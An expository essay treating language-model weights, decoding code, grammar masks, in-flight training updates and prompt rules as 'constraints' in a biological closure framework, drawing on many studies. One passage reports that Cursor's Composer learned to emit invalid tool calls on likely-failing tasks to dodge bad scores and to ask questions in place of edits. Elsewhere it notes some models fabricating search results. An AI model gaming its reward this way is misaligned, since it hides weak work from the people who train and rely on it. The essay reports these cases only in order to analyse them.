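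Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists when the company withdraws its models. Many model names include a date that identifies one snapshot. Claude Opus 4.5 is dated 1 November 2025 and is due to retire on 22 January 2027, nearly fifteen months later. Among the dated models that have already retired, this interval ranged from 12 months for Opus 4.1 to about 25 months for Haiku 3. One year is therefore a cautious estimate of how long a set of weights stays in service.

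| Process | Time at 65 tokens per second | How many fit into one year |
|---|---|---|
| One decoding step | 15 milliseconds | about 2 billion |
| An output of 1,000 tokens | 15 seconds | about 2 million |
| An output of 100,000 tokens | 26 minutes | about 20,000 |

The weights meet the second condition for both processes by a wide margin. Even at half a second per step, a year contains more than 60 million steps. As with lactase, it doesn't matter how long the provider repeats the process.

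A whole job can differ from an inference run. If the user switches models halfway through repairing main.py, no single checkpoint constrains the job throughout.

Retiring a model ends the service without altering the model's weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights for the long term, but requests to a retired model fail. A checkpoint that no program reads may be perfectly conserved, but it fails the first condition because it does not affect any text.

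### The code around the model

An agent's code runs in two places, and parts of the code in each may count as constraints. Inference software on the provider's machines loads the weights and carries out the decoding steps. The harness, often on the user's computer, sends the text and acts on the result.

The simplest constraint is the decoding loop in the inference software. It gets the model's probabilities for the next token, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the model produces a stop marker or the output reaches a maximum length. Without the loop, the model would compute one set of probabilities and the text would never grow. The loop's instructions don't change during a run, even one of 100,000 steps.

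The sampling rule determines how the software draws the token. Yang and colleagues used a common rule that keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it needs to reach a total probability of at least 0.9, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the weights give four tokens the probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The first three add up to 0.95, so the rule keeps them and divides each by 0.95, which gives about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The fourth token can no longer be drawn. Each step produces a new set of kept tokens because the text has changed, but the threshold and the procedure stay the same, so the rule is the constraint here.

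How much the sampling rule matters depends on the weights. Yang and colleagues found that aligned models respond much less to which rule is used, because their branching factor is near 1.2 and there is hardly anything to cut off. So a rule that clearly has causal power over a base model's output may have a negligible effect on an aligned model's. Whether one part of the system counts as a constraint can depend on what another part is doing.

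Anthropic removed three settings that let users adjust the sampling rule (temperature, top_p and top_k) from the October 2026 version of its API. Requests that include them now return an error, and the company recommends steering the model with prompts instead. The process still includes a sampling rule, since the software has to pick each token somehow.

A tool definition is part text and part code. For a web search tool, the text describes the search in the context window, and the code runs the search when the model's output requests one. The description can only shift the probabilities of the model's outputs, by way of the weights. The code handles every request the same way, and if it has no entry for a tool, a request for that tool remains text. Autodesk Research's *Constrain the Agent, Not the User* reports that, in practice, models often sidestep constraints that developers put into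 prompts, and that the same constraints are more effective when the harness enforces them.

### Grammar masks

Programs that read a model's output usually need it in a fixed format. A common one is JSON, which arranges data as named fields between braces. A developer can supply a schema that lists the permitted fields, and the inference software turns it into rules for which tokens may come next at each point. For instance, the output can only begin with an opening brace.

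The software enforces these rules with a mask. Before there are any probabilities, the weights give every token v a score z(v), called a logit. Let m(v) be 1 if the grammar permits v at this point and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

p(v) = m(v) e^z(v) / Σ m(u) e^z(u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. (In practice the software sets the forbidden scores to minus infinity, which has the same effect.) Since e^z is positive for any finite score, the weights alone can make a token as unlikely as you please but never strictly impossible. The mask makes it impossible. A token with m(v) = 0 will not appear however long the process runs. Enzymes and weights are limiting only in the sense of favouring one outcome, but a mask removes outcomes at every time scale.

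The mask changes from step to step because a field name and a closing brace belong in different places. But the grammar and the text so far determine the current position in the grammar. The compiled grammar stays the same as the text grows, and that is all conservation requires.

In 2026, a commercial agent for analysing foreign-trade inquiries provided an unusually clear example of such a constraint. It had tools for looking up a buyer's background on the web, but it stopped using them when its developers also required answers in JSON. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) investigated why in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*. They gave six open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and one closed model a task that they needed outside information to do properly. Each model had five rounds with tools only, five with tools and a schema, and five with a schema only.

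Every model called its tools in every round when it had only tools, but none of the open-weight models ever called them when they also had a schema. More than 200 further queries to one of these models, Qwen3.6-35B, also produced no tool calls. Some models left fields empty, and others made up search results. The result was the same whether the schema had three fields or more than twenty, and even when the developers switched on the setting that is supposed to make tool calls compulsory.

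Li and colleagues traced the cause through the source code of SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that opens with an angle bracket, and the mask for the schema blocked that tag. JSON allows an angle bracket inside quoted text, although Li and colleagues state that it never does. But an output that must open with a brace can't open with a tool call, and after the brace, the grammar doesn't allow one outside quotation marks.

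They then varied the weights and the code separately. To vary the weights, they retrained the model on up to 6,000 examples and also tried reinforcement learning. Neither restored the tool calls, because the mask acts after the weights have produced their scores. To vary the code, they split the job into two passes, the first with tools and no schema and the second with a schema and no tools. Without any retraining, tool use rose from 0 to 100 per cent, and the answers were still valid JSON. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that a diagram can only suggest what causal role each part of a system plays, and that interventions, among other evidence, have to confirm it. The two-pass experiment is such an intervention, and it shows that the constraint is in the code.

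The evidence is firmest for Qwen models in SGLang. The result was the same in vLLM, another program for running models. Both programs used the same component to build their masks, so we would expect this agreement if the mask were responsible, although Li and colleagues at one point take it as a sign that the cause lies in the models. Nobody traced the mechanism for the other families, whose tool calls may have a different format. The closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, called its tools in every condition where it had them, perhaps because OpenAI enforces schemas in some other way.

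Li and colleagues also suggest that models may prioritise the schema over the tools when they have to satisfy both. Some answers contained a field stating that a search was needed, but no search followed. Such a priority isn't needed to explain this in the Qwen models, because their weights could still favour a search while the mask let them express it only in the schema's fields.

### One file in three roles

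A coding assistant writes and runs code, so the same file can be a product of one process and a constraint on another.

A running program exists as a copy in the computer's memory. The loaded copies of the decoding loop, the sampling rule and the mask constrain each step of an inference run.

The *stored file* constrains the start of the program, because it determines what the computer loads and the loading leaves it unchanged. By Montévil and Mossio's second definition, the running copy depends on the stored file, because the file constrains a process that produces the features the running copy needs. Likewise, the checkpoint on disk constrains the loading of the model. This loading produces the loaded weights, which then constrain the decoding steps.

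When an assistant applies its patch to line 42, main.py is the text being edited, and the process transforms it from the old version (A) to the corrected version (B). When the assistant then runs the project's tests, main.py is a constraint again because it affects their results and stays unchanged.

Messenger RNA is likewise first the product of one process in the cell and then a constraint on another. Calling something "code" therefore doesn't settle whether it is a constraint, so an engineer who lists an agent's files also has to note what is happening to each one.

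When an assistant edits main.py, its patch has to use the names and functions that other files define, and these stay the same during the edit. Over months, a project's structure and its contributors' activity influence each other. *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems* (2025) examines 50 large collaborative software projects over a combined 11,042 months. It compares the influence in each direction using Granger causality, a statistical test of whether the past of one quantity helps to forecast another. The ratio of structure's influence to activity's rose from 0.71 to 0.94 in mature projects, where the two were close to balanced. This is consistent with code being both a product of work and a constraint on later work. But a forecast over months can't show which files stayed the same during a particular edit, so it can't replace testing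 the two conditions, and the paper doesn't claim to have found closure in the underlying mechanism.

If an assistant edits the source file of its own harness during a session, the program in memory usually continues in its old form until someone restarts it, so the edit changes the file but not the constraint on the current run. Some programs, however, read their code from the file as they run. The Unix shell bash, for example, reads a script piece by piece, so an edit can alter the rest of a run already under way. A script edited this way is not conserved during the run, so it fails the test as a constraint on the run as a whole, though it may still pass for each single command.

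## What happens when the weights change while the model is running?

Fixed weights pass the conservation test because ordinary inference never writes to them. Training, however, has to change the weights, and some training systems now do so while the model is partway through a text.

These systems use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a batch of problems, a program scores them, and a second program, the trainer, adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Each adjustment is an *optimiser step*. Conventionally, all the processors alternate together between generating answers with one set of weights and training on the results. This wastes capacity because answers differ in length. As the shorter ones finish, the processors have less and less to do until the longest is complete, which can take several minutes.

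### Loading new weights in the middle of a text

Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, remove this wait with *in-flight weight updates*. They divide the processors into two groups that work at the same time, one generating text and the other training. The generating group repeats a short cycle:

1. It sends finished answers to the trainer and starts new ones in their place.
2. It checks whether the trainer has new weights ready. If so, it pauses briefly and loads them over a fast network.
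3. It continues every unfinished text with the weights it now holds, then goes back to the first step.

If an update arrives when an answer is 500 tokens long, those 500 tokens stay, and the new weights generate token 501. The KV cache also stays, so the new weights work from keys and values that the old weights computed for those tokens, which differ from the ones the new weights would have produced. Piché and colleagues call such a cache stale. The software could recompute it after each update, but that would slow generation.

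Piché and colleagues tried the method on Qwen 2.5, a model with seven billion weights, using 17,000 mathematics problems and 128 graphics processors, of which 48 generated text and 80 trained the model. The model reached the same average reward about twice as fast as with a conventional version that took 32 optimiser steps after each round of generation. They used 32 steps because training became unstable with 64. The speedup is approximate because they partly estimated the conventional version's speed.

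### How much separation is left?

The *lag* of a token is the number of optimiser steps between the weights that produced it and the weights that the trainer is now improving. Early tokens in a long text have the largest lag, because the most updates have arrived since the model wrote them. Piché and colleagues give a formula for the maximum:

maximum lag = ⌈t_gen / t_train⌉

Here t_gen is the longest time the model takes to generate a text, t_train is the time for one optimiser step, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the longest text takes ten minutes and an optimiser step takes one minute, the maximum lag is ten steps.

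Piché and colleagues use the formula to judge how out of date their training data are, but it also shows how separate the time scales still are. We can define a *separation ratio* as the average time between relevant changes to a candidate constraint, divided by the time scale of the process it channels. If every optimiser step counts as a relevant change, the ratio for the longest text is t_train / t_gen, the reciprocal of the lag formula before rounding, which is 1/10 in the example. In the same system, a text that takes 20 seconds has a ratio of 3, and about two out of three such texts would be finished without any update.

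The engineers partly control this ratio through how they divide up the processors. Moving some from generation to training increases the lag, because each optimiser step takes less time and the remaining generators, which have to work on more texts at once, take longer to finish each one. Doubling the total number of processors while keeping everything else the same doubles the lag of the earliest tokens. The same model working on the same problems can therefore use one set of weights for a whole answer in one laboratory and ten sets in another.

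### The weights constrain each step but not the whole run

The formula for the probability of a whole output had the same θ in every factor. With in-flight updates, each factor needs its own:

P(y₁ … y_N | x) = p(y₁ | x; θ_v(1)) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ_v(2)) × … × p(y_N | x, y₁ … y_N₋₁; θ_v(N))

where v(t) is the version of the weights in use when the model produces token t. *Li²SAO* (2026), which describes a training system of this kind, numbers the versions token by token in the same way. Its software also records the probability of each token as the model produces it, so the trainer doesn't need the old weights to work it out later. (A stale cache complicates the formula, because a late token then also depends on the earlier versions that filled the cache.)

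Each factor still contains only one version of the weights, the current one. In Piché and colleagues' system, the new weights arrive between decoding steps, so the weights are the same before and after each step and count as a constraint on it. But no single set of weights is in place for the whole run, so strictly speaking none constrains all of it. The architecture does last, because an update changes the numbers in the network but not how its layers connect. The decoding loop and the sampling rule also last.

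*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, follows Piché and colleagues but loads the new weights without pausing generation. This method relies on the generating software being thread-safe, which means that parts of a program running at the same time don't corrupt each other's data. If an update did arrive in the middle of a decoding step, the early layers would compute with old weights and the later layers with new ones. The weights would then fail the conservation test even for that single step, so they would not be a constraint on it. Olmo 3's training ran up to four times faster with in-flight updates and lost no accuracy.

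### How other training systems handle the change

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) used in-flight updates to train a model with 106 billion weights on up to 512 processors. Its system discards a text if more than a set number of versions of the weights contributed to it. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a stricter limit for a model three times that size, where a text can be at most one optimiser step old. The Motif 3 system kept the stale caches instead of recomputing them.

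In some of Motif 3's training tasks, the model worked as an agent at a terminal for up to 100 turns or one hour, and earned a reward only if the final result passed a check. Because these jobs can run so long, the agent's weights can change partway through one.

Other systems preserve more of the separation. The system in *KV4-RL* (2026) keeps the tokens of an unfinished text but recomputes their KV cache with the new weights before it continues. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that runs several versions of the weights side by side, so that each text finishes with the version that began it. One set of weights then constrains the whole run, even though the trainer has moved on to newer ones. This also lets any machine with the same version take over an unfinished text together with its cache.

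*DORA* presents recomputing the cache as unavoidable when versions of the weights are mixed, but Olmo 3 and Motif 3 mixed versions and left the cache stale. Long texts and frequent training don't by themselves prevent the weights from staying fixed during a run. Engineers let them change because this makes training faster or simpler.

All of these systems are used for training. A provider has no comparable reason in ordinary service to replace the weights in the middle of a user's output.

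### Is a small change close enough to no change?

Montévil and Mossio accept approximate conservation if there is a good argument for it. One optimiser step changes the weights very little, so even thirty steps may leave them similar enough to count as conserved.

Piché and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every optimiser step of a training run, then generated texts while switching from each checkpoint to the next. Each text could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and the maximum lag was 32. The first switch came after 128 tokens and the rest came every 64 tokens, so a full-length text used 31 checkpoints. After the first switch, the separation ratio was 64 for a single decoding step and 1/32 for a full-length text.

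They then measured how far these mixed texts diverged from what the newest checkpoint would have written by itself, using the KL divergence, also called the relative entropy D(p‖q). They ran the test at the start of training, after 100 steps and after 190 steps. Each time, the mixed texts stayed close to the newest checkpoint. The divergence was only slightly larger when they left the cache stale than when they recomputed it.

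This does not establish that the weights are approximately conserved, because testing for that requires comparing the weights before the run with the weights after it. The mixed texts would stay close to the newest checkpoint even if the weights had changed a good deal, because their later tokens come from checkpoints that are nearly as new. Piché and colleagues also made the before-and-after comparison, as a stand-in for conventional training. They generated whole texts with the first checkpoint and measured how far these diverged from later checkpoints. The divergence was consistently higher than for the mixed texts, and it grew with the lag. So the weights drift during a run, and they drift further the more updates it contains.

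Whether this drift matters depends on the process. It may be negligible when the model is writing the answer to a mathematics problem, but the trainer has to account for it when learning from that answer. For each token, the trainer divides the probability under the current weights by the probability under the weights that produced the token, and uses this ratio to correct its calculation. If the weights had not changed, the ratio would be 1, apart from the effect of small differences between the generating and training software. Piché and colleagues cap the ratio at 5, and Motif 3's trainer keeps it between 0.2 and 5.

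From these ratios, Piché and colleagues also calculate an *effective sample size*, which is 1 when all the ratios are equal and falls towards 0 as they spread out:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / (N Σ wᵢ²)

where wᵢ is the ratio for sample i and N is the number of samples. In their main experiment, some tokens had a lag of about 50 optimiser steps, but the effective sample size was similar to that of conventional training with only eight steps per round. The maximum lag therefore overstates how out of date the data are as a whole, since most tokens are newer than the oldest ones.

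Fast dependence offers another possible way to defend treating the weights as a constraint, since optimiser steps remake them quickly relative to the text, much as cells keep replacing the enzyme involved in bone mineralisation. But a cell replaces an enzyme molecule with an equivalent one, whereas each optimiser step is meant to make the weights better at earning the reward. These changes add up, and Qwen 2.5 went from solving 31.6 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a standard test, before training to 81 per cent after training with in-flight updates. The comparison with enzymes would work better late in training, when the model has stopped improving and the updates mostly cancel out.

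Using test scores to argue that a change is too small to matter raises a similar difficulty. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) studied stale caches across much larger updates, from one released version of a model to the next. They gave each new version the cache its predecessor had computed for a long prompt. The prompt listed many pairs of keys and values, and the model had to return the value for one key. The table shows the results for prompts of 32,000 tokens.

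| Update | Correct with its own cache | Correct with the old cache | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 25.5% | 31.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55.2% | 13.0% | 78.3% |

The last column gives the share of the new version's correct answers that became wrong when it used the old cache. In the third row, the old cache made 13 of the 49 correct answers wrong, but the overall score still rose because the cache also corrected 24 wrong ones. Tao and colleagues also found that two answers could begin with the same token and then differ in content or stop at different points. Anyone arguing for approximate conservation therefore has to specify which features of the output matter and measure them.

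Experiments by Tao and colleagues also show that old weights can affect a text after new ones have replaced them. Given a prompt of 2,000 tokens, a DeepSeek model with only pre-training got no answers right, because it typically repeated the question. When they gave it the cache from a later version of the model, it got 91 per cent right with its own weights unchanged. The prompt included an instruction to return only the value, and the cache carried the later version's processing of that instruction.

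### A new checkpoint every five hours

A company can also bring training closer to ordinary service by retraining a model on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day.

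The company ran A/B tests, giving different users different versions, to check whether users benefited. With the newer version of Composer 1.5, code the model had edited stayed in users' projects 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller figures are.

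Some of the changes between checkpoints were much more noticeable. At first, training discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if the engineers hadn't noticed and changed the reward. A user who made the same request on two days could have got an edit on one and a question on the other. The weights clearly did change between checkpoints in ways that affected the output.

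How much this matters depends on the length of the process. The table assumes a new checkpoint every five hours and, as before, a speed of 65 tokens per second, though Composer's speed may differ.

| Process | Time scale | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One decoding step | 15 milliseconds | 1.2 million |
| An output of 1,000 tokens | 15 seconds | 1,200 |
| An output of 100,000 tokens | 26 minutes | about 12 |
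| A job lasting five hours | 5 hours | 1 |
| A project lasting a week | 168 hours | 0.03 |

Even at this pace, the weights count as a constraint on nearly every output. The separation disappears only for long jobs, which are becoming more common. Composer gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Such a job could start on one checkpoint and finish on another, even if each output came from a single checkpoint. A company could prevent this by keeping each job on the checkpoint that started it, as *DORA*'s system does with texts.

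Some of what goes into a model lasts much longer than five hours. According to Cursor, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from the same open checkpoint, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

### Models whose parts change at different speeds

In the systems described so far, an update replaces most or all of the weights at once. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes models in which some weights change more often than others. It defines a component's *update frequency* as the number of times it is updated per unit of time, where one unit is one update on one data point, such as a token. A component with a higher frequency counts as faster. If two components, A and B, have the same frequency, A counts as faster when computing B's state at a given moment requires A's state first. The paper uses these rules to sort all of a model's components into levels.

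A standard transformer, the architecture of most current language models, contains only the two extremes. Its feed-forward blocks, which hold much of what the model learned in training, have a frequency of 0 when the model is in use. Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, has a frequency of ∞, because the model computes its result afresh from the context and doesn't update a stored summary. (The weights that produce the keys and values for attention are as fixed as the feed-forward blocks.)

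The separation ratio is 1/(f × τ), where f is a component's update frequency per token and τ is the time scale of a process in tokens. The ratio falls from infinity to 0 as f rises from 0 to infinity. A block that changes every 512 tokens has a ratio of 512 for one decoding step and about 0.5 for an output of 1,000 tokens, so it is a constraint on each step but not on the whole output. However, update frequency counts every update, whether or not it affects a relevant feature, and doesn't measure causal power. It can therefore help with Montévil and Mossio's second condition but can't replace their test.

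Behrouz and colleagues fill the gap between the extremes with a *continuum memory system*. It replaces the single feed-forward block with a chain of blocks, each of which has its own interval C:

- If the number of tokens so far is a multiple of C, the software adjusts the block's weights using the errors it has collected over the last C tokens.
- Otherwise, the block's weights stay exactly as they are.

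Blocks updated at short intervals adapt to recent text, while blocks updated at long intervals keep older knowledge. This is meant to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier knowledge as it learns something new. If an update overwrites knowledge in a fast block, a slower block may still have it.

Their model *Hope* combines this chain with a still faster component that updates its own weights as it processes text. The Hope-Attention variant combines the chain with ordinary attention instead. To test continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues converted the feed-forward blocks of existing Llama 3 models into chains and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. For comparison, they gave the original models the same extra training but left their blocks fixed, so these models could learn only from the text in their context.

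In one set of tests, the models sorted short texts into categories that were introduced in stages. The categories were 150 kinds of user request in the first test, 77 kinds of banking query in the second and 70 Wikipedia topics in the third. Hope was the most accurate in all three, ahead of the models with fixed blocks and two methods designed for continual learning. In another test, the models had to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English. The models with fixed blocks did about as well as Hope or somewhat worse when they learned only one of the languages. When they had to learn one after the other, their performance fell almost to what they could do from pre-training alone. Each additional level of memory helped, and with three extra levels Hope nearly matched what the fixed-block models had achieved on one language at a time.

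The extremes are still needed alongside the intermediate levels. Behrouz and colleagues also trained models from scratch and tested whether they could find a particular line in a 16,000-token text. The transformer succeeded 61.4 per cent of the time and Hope-Attention 60.8 per cent, but Hope, which has no ordinary attention, succeeded only 14.8 per cent of the time. A memory that compresses text as it comes in loses details that attention can still look up.

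*Test-time training* also changes weights during use. Part of the model trains on the text while the model reads it, and what that part learns disappears with the context. Behrouz and colleagues therefore regard it as a form of learning from context. They compared several models with 1.3 billion weights on eight tests of language and common-sense reasoning. TTT, which uses test-time training, averaged 55.6 per cent, a transformer 53.4 per cent and Hope 58.0 per cent. At that size, at least, changing some weights during use didn't reduce general ability.

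Test-time training is an awkward case for the conservation test. The block's weights change while the model reads a text, and the software resets them before the next text begins. An enzyme also returns to its original state, but it does so as part of the reaction, whereas the reset is a separate operation. Unless we count the reset as part of the process, the block fails the test, as ATP does when another process has to replenish it. It is clearer to treat the block's starting weights and its working copy as separate things. The starting weights stay the same and constrain how the model reads every text, while the working copy changes as the model reads each one.

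## Are prompts and earlier text constraints, or material being transformed?

A decoding step turns a text of n tokens into a text of n + 1 tokens, so the text looks like the material that the process transforms. But the system prompt is part of that text, and an instruction in it to reply in French affects every answer the model writes. The prompt therefore seems to be both material and constraint, unlike the weights and program code, which lie outside the text they help to produce.

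### A step adds to the text and takes nothing away

A decoding step adds one token to the end of the text and leaves the existing tokens unchanged, rather than using them up as baking uses up flour. The text grows much like a brick wall, where each new brick rests on the ones already in place.

We can therefore describe the process more narrowly, as a step that changes position n + 1 from empty (A) to filled (B). The candidate constraint C is the first n tokens. The step leaves these tokens unchanged, so they meet Montévil and Mossio's second condition. Their keys and values in the KV cache also stay the same, because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. The step does use up other things, such as electricity and the random number the software uses to draw the token.

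The text does change in length and in which token comes last, so the constraint is the existing tokens in their order, not the text as a whole.

The first condition is easier to test for a prompt than for the weights, because the model can still run without the prompt. We can delete the instruction to reply in French, recompute the next-token probabilities, and measure the difference with the relative entropy D(p‖q). If the user wrote in English, the difference should be large at the first word of the answer. A few words later it may be much smaller, because an answer that begins in French will probably continue in French even without the instruction. By then the instruction acts partly through the words it helped produce.

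### Six tokens from the job with main.py

Suppose the assistant has read main.py and now tells the user where the fault is. Let P stand for all the text before the answer, including the standing instructions, the request and the file. If we count each word as one token, the answer "The error is on line 42" takes six steps:

| Step | Text that stays the same | Token added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | The |
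| 2 | P The | error |
| 3 | P The error | is |
| 4 | P The error is | on |
| 5 | P The error is on | line |
| 6 | P The error is on line | 42 |

Step 5 produces "line", which is then part of the constraint on step 6. If step 5 had drawn "column", a different number would probably have followed. P constrains all six steps, "The" constrains the last five, and "42" constrains nothing until the model takes another step. No token constrains the step that produces it, so the two roles don't conflict. Messenger RNA and main.py also have both roles, but a token goes from product to constraint within milliseconds.

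In Montévil and Mossio's terms, "42" depends on "line" because "line" constrains the step that produces "42". This dependence is neither slow nor fast, since making a token and acting on the next one each take one step. The proof that closure needs both slow and fast dependence ruled out equal time scales, on the ground that a constraint can't stay unchanged at the time scale at which a process is making it. That is reasonable for an enzyme, which the cell keeps making while the enzyme works, but tokens are an exception because each is complete before it constrains anything. They still can't form a closed loop within the text, because a later token never helps to produce an earlier one.

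### The same words with less effect

The relevant features of a prompt are mainly its words and their order, which stay the same as long as the harness doesn't change the text. But a rule in the prompt can lose its effect as more text accumulates after it, even if its wording stays the same.

Attention offers one possible reason. At each step, the model weighs the earlier tokens against one another many times over. In one such calculation, token i receives the share

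aᵢ = e^sᵢ / Σ e^sⱼ

where sᵢ is a score for how relevant token i is at this step and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The shares always add up to 1, so every new token competes with the old ones. If all the scores were equal, a rule of 20 tokens would get 0.8 per cent of the total in a text of 2,600 tokens and 0.16 per cent in a text of 12,600. A trained model doesn't give equal scores, however, and it could score the rule highly enough to make up for the extra text.

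We could describe such a decline in two ways. If the relevant feature is the rule's wording, the rule is conserved but loses its causal power, like a road sign hidden by a hedge, so it fails the first condition. If the relevant feature is the rule's share of attention, that share isn't conserved, so the rule fails the second. The first description seems better, because the share depends on the rest of the text as well as on the rule.

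### Do rules lose force in long conversations?

Experiments can show whether this happens in practice. Researchers who study language models often call rules in a prompt "constraints" in the everyday sense, whether or not the rules have any effect. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports the largest test comparing prohibitions with requirements, with 4,416 trials of 12 models from eight providers.

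In each trial, the model helped investigate a fault in a web application. At turn 2 it read a file containing eight rules about the form of its replies. Three required each reply to begin with "STATUS:", end with an audit tag and include an incident number. The other five banned bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a long report, and a program checked the report against all eight rules. Nearly every combination of model, turn and type of added text had about 30 trials.

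The decline was clearest in Mistral Large 3. These are the shares of its reports that obeyed each rule when the conversation had no added text:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
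| End with the audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The requirements held, but so did two of the prohibitions, and a third weakened only a little. The file's instruction to use only numbered lists and never bullet points weakened most, and it combined a requirement with a prohibition.

Gamage kept separate records for each rule in only four models. In Qwen 3.5, compliance with the rule against bullet points fell from 60 to 10 per cent, but the model also left out the required audit tag in more than half of its reports at every depth. In Nemotron, compliance with the same rule fell from 77 to 43 per cent by turn 10, then recovered to 63 per cent by turn 25. Gemma 4 31B showed no decline. It followed all eight rules in every trial without added text, and broke a rule in only two of the 185 trials with added text. Nobody has established why Gemma's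 compliance held up, but compliance evidently doesn't have to fall as a conversation grows.

The models also received the rules in a file rather than in the system prompt, although Gamage applies the results to system prompts. A model may treat a rule in a file as less binding than one in the system prompt.

To separate the effect of extra text from that of extra turns, Gamage ran another set of trials with descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, were also tested with 20 descriptions of monitoring tools, which were slightly longer but unrelated to cloud operations. The monitoring text accounted for 38 per cent of the effect in Gemini and none of it in Llama, so length alone doesn't explain the harm. This is consistent with the attention formula, which gives tokens with higher scores a larger share of attention.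 But Gamage didn't measure attention, and neither model was among the four with records for each rule, so the control can't explain the decline in Mistral.

The double role of tokens suggests another explanation, which Gamage also considers. When a reply begins with "STATUS:", that word stays in the text and makes the next reply more likely to begin the same way, so obeying a requirement creates examples for later replies to copy. Obeying a prohibition on bullet points creates no such example, but a single violation gives later replies a list to copy. Copying could also explain Qwen's trouble with the audit tag, because a model that often omits the tag fills the conversation with examples of replies without it. To test this explanation, Gamage proposes replacing the model's earlier replies with ones that obey every rule and then testing the model late in the conversation. Nobody has yet reported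 the result of such a test.

### How general is the decline?

A larger study with longer conversations, *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), also found a decline. It tested 11 models in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, using rules taken from real users' chats. When the user gave a single rule at the start, accuracy fell by 26 per cent on average between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12 per cent. When the user introduced three rules one at a time, the average fall was 63 per cent.

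When a conversation became too long for a model, the software cut off the oldest part, which could include the rule itself, so missing text may have caused some of this fall. But accuracy still fell by 27 per cent in a version of the test where the user kept adding and replacing rules, and every current rule came from the last 15 turns. When the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns, accuracy returned to its first-turn level with each new rule, then declined again, often faster than before. A rule's position in the text therefore seems to matter, not only the text's total length.

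Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found almost no average decline. Their seven models, most of them newer than those in Canaverde and colleagues' study, gave satisfactory replies 90.9 per cent of the time at turn 3 and 90.0 per cent at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64 to 54 per cent and accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. In a further test, the other six models followed the rule in 94.4 per cent of replies at turn 12 and 90.3 per cent at turn 50. Whether and how fast a rule loses force seems to depend heavily on the model.

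After each failure, Zhu and Yuan also copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to state the rule. It could in 70 of the 79 cases. The rule's words were intact and the model could still read them, but its reply hadn't followed them.

But a rule can still affect a model that breaks it. At turn 50, the models could state every numerical rule and obeyed 79 per cent of them, and all five failures came from miscounting. A model that aims at 100 words and writes 110 is still responding to the limit, which is enough for the first condition. Even Mistral's 20 per cent at turn 25 could reflect some influence if the model would have used bullet points every time without the rule. Measuring a rule's effect requires running the same conversation without it, and neither Gamage nor Zhu and Yuan report that comparison.

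### Compaction turns the text into material

The harness adds to the text in an ordinary turn and replaces it in compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the result of an ordinary turn as H ⊕ x, where H is the history so far, x is the next message, and ⊕ means adding at the end. Once the length of H reaches a set fraction of the model's maximum, the harness replaces H with a shorter text Ĥ. With a maximum of 128,000 tokens and a fraction of 80 per cent, this happens at about 100,000 tokens.

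While the model writes the summary, H is in the context window and constrains every step. The harness then discards H and continues from Ĥ. In this replacement, H is the material and Ĥ is the product. A rule in H can keep constraining the agent only if the summary restates it or the harness puts it back.

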